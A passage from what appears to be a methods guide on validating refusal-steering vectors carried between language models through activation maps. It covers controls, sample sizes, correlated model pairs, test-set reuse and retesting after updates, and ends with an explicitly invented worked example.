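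*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* sent random source directions through its map and removed any overlap with the receiving model's refusal direction. This control tests whether the refusal part of the transferred vector matters, but it would miss a map that turns almost any input into refusal. The team should therefore also run it without removing the overlap. The study's mismatched-prompt control is also useful. Fitting the rotation on activations from different prompts reduced the transferred harm probe's AUC from 1.00 to 0.33.

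A vector can pass such controls without having the intended effect. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* mapped a vector from Llama to Qwen and raised Qwen's accuracy at spotting contradictions from 6% to 97%, while a random map left it at 6%. But the original vector mostly pushed Llama to answer "contradiction". On problems where that answer was wrong, it cut Llama's accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. The controls showed that the vector's direction mattered, but not that it improved the model's reasoning.

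The refusal equivalent is a vector that only makes words such as "I can't" more likely. The team can test for this by raising the probability of those words directly. If that produces the same pattern of correct and false refusals as the vector, the vector is probably no more selective than changing the model's opening words.

### How many prompts

Finding no failures in a small test is weak evidence of safety. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the highest failure rate still compatible with no failures in n independent trials:

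upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 64 prompts, the number Armstrong's group used in each refusal test, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/64), or 4.6%. An edit that fails on one harmful request in 22 could pass without any observed failures. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one failure occurs, the 1% limit requires about 470 prompts.

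Comparing two edits can take even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in refusals from 90% to 85%, a team needs about 680 prompts per edit if it tests each edit on separate prompts. It can use far fewer if it runs both edits on the same prompts and compares the results prompt by prompt. If 8% of prompts change from refused to answered and 3% change the other way, about 340 are enough. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does this kind of calculation and also corrects for multiple comparisons.

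These numbers assume independent prompts. Ten paraphrases of one request, or ten replies to it, give less information than ten different requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that treat related questions as a cluster.

### Why model pairs are not independent

Five models give 20 ordered pairs, but each model appears in eight of them. If one model responds poorly to steering, every pair that uses it as the receiving model will look bad.

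Truong and Phan's result shows how much it matters whether the pairs are treated as independent. They had to choose among four candidate networks in each of 20 pairs and were right every time. If the pairs were independent, guessing would achieve this about once in a trillion attempts. Their test instead relabels the five networks in all 120 possible ways, using the same relabelling in every pair. Only the true labelling gets every pair right, so the p-value is 1/120, or 0.008, the smallest this test can give with five networks.

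The same problem affects averages. Armstrong and colleagues carried refusal vectors through maps fitted on ordinary questions, and got a 95% interval of 47–59% when they resampled pairs and 37–70% when they resampled models. The wider interval is the right one for predicting how well the method would work on new models. A team with only one pair of models can validate its own edit, but has little basis for claiming that the method works on other models.

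### Why the test set can't choose the settings

Suppose a team tries 20 combinations of layer and strength, each with a true refusal rate of 50%. If the team tests each combination on a separate sample of 64 prompts, the standard error of each measured rate is about 6 points, and the best result will average about 62%. The extra 12 points are luck and would disappear on new prompts. Using the same 64 prompts for every combination usually reduces this inflation because it makes the results more alike, but it doesn't remove it.

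Refitting a map after seeing the final test results has the same effect. A team that expects to refit should reserve a second test set.

### Retesting after an update

An update can mean new weights, further training, compression to fewer bits or a different chat template. Only updates to the receiving model matter, because a new version of the source model doesn't affect a vector that the team has already installed.

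*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable design. It puts the same questions to both versions and compares the answers in pairs. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent drift means the test is faulty, because there is no real difference to find. The design fixes how large a change counts as negligible before the results are seen.

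This last step matters because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Suppose the team will accept a change in refusals of up to 3 points. If it measures a 1-point drop with an interval from a 4-point drop to a 2-point rise, the true drop could exceed the limit, so the edit hasn't passed and the team needs to test more prompts.

### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to use a single map to carry a collection of edits from its old model to a new one. It tests refusal first because it can build a native refusal vector for comparison. The team requires that the mapped vector reach at least 80% recovery, that no control exceed 20%, and that the model refuse at most 10% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. It sets aside 300 of these harmless requests and 300 harmful ones for the final test.

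The map looks good by two measures. The best pair of layers has a debiased CKA of 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 for shuffled prompts, and a ridge map fitted on 5,000 ordinary questions has an R² of 0.72 on new ones.

Along the native refusal direction, the real harmful and harmless groups are 10 units apart, but the map puts them only 3 units apart. Each group's average is therefore off by 3.5. Within each group the variance is 4, and the map leaves 3 of it unexplained:

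R²ᵤ = 1 − (3.5² + 3) / (5² + 4) = 0.47

Coverage is only 0.74. The team adds 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests to the fitting set and refits the map. The mapped gap rises to 9.6, R²ᵤ to 0.93 and coverage to 0.98, while the ordinary R² barely changes. The mapped activations also look normal.

The team then uses its selection prompts to find strengths at which the native and carried vectors cause refusals about 90% of the time. It freezes these settings and runs the final test.

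| Vector added | Harmful requests refused | Recovery | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 4% |
| Native | 91% | 100% | 7% |
| Carried | 88% | 94% | 19% |
| Random, equal disturbance | 42% | 4% | 5% |
| Random source direction through the map | 47% | 14% | 8% |
| Carried through a map fitted on shuffled pairs | 45% | 10% | 7% |

The carried vector passes step 7, with 94% recovery and no control above 14%. It fails step 8 because it makes the model refuse 19% of the harmless requests, 12 percentage points more than with the native vector. The 95% interval for that difference is about 7 to 17 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

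The cosine similarity between the carried and native vectors is 0.78. Scaling the carried vector to push towards refusal as strongly as the native vector therefore also introduces a perpendicular component 0.8 times as long as the native vector. Adding this component alone raises false refusals from 4% to 15%. It did not show up in step 4 because R²ᵤ measures errors only along the native direction.

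The team could refit the map but would then need new test prompts. Since the native vector meets all the criteria, the team installs it and doesn't use the map for its other edits.
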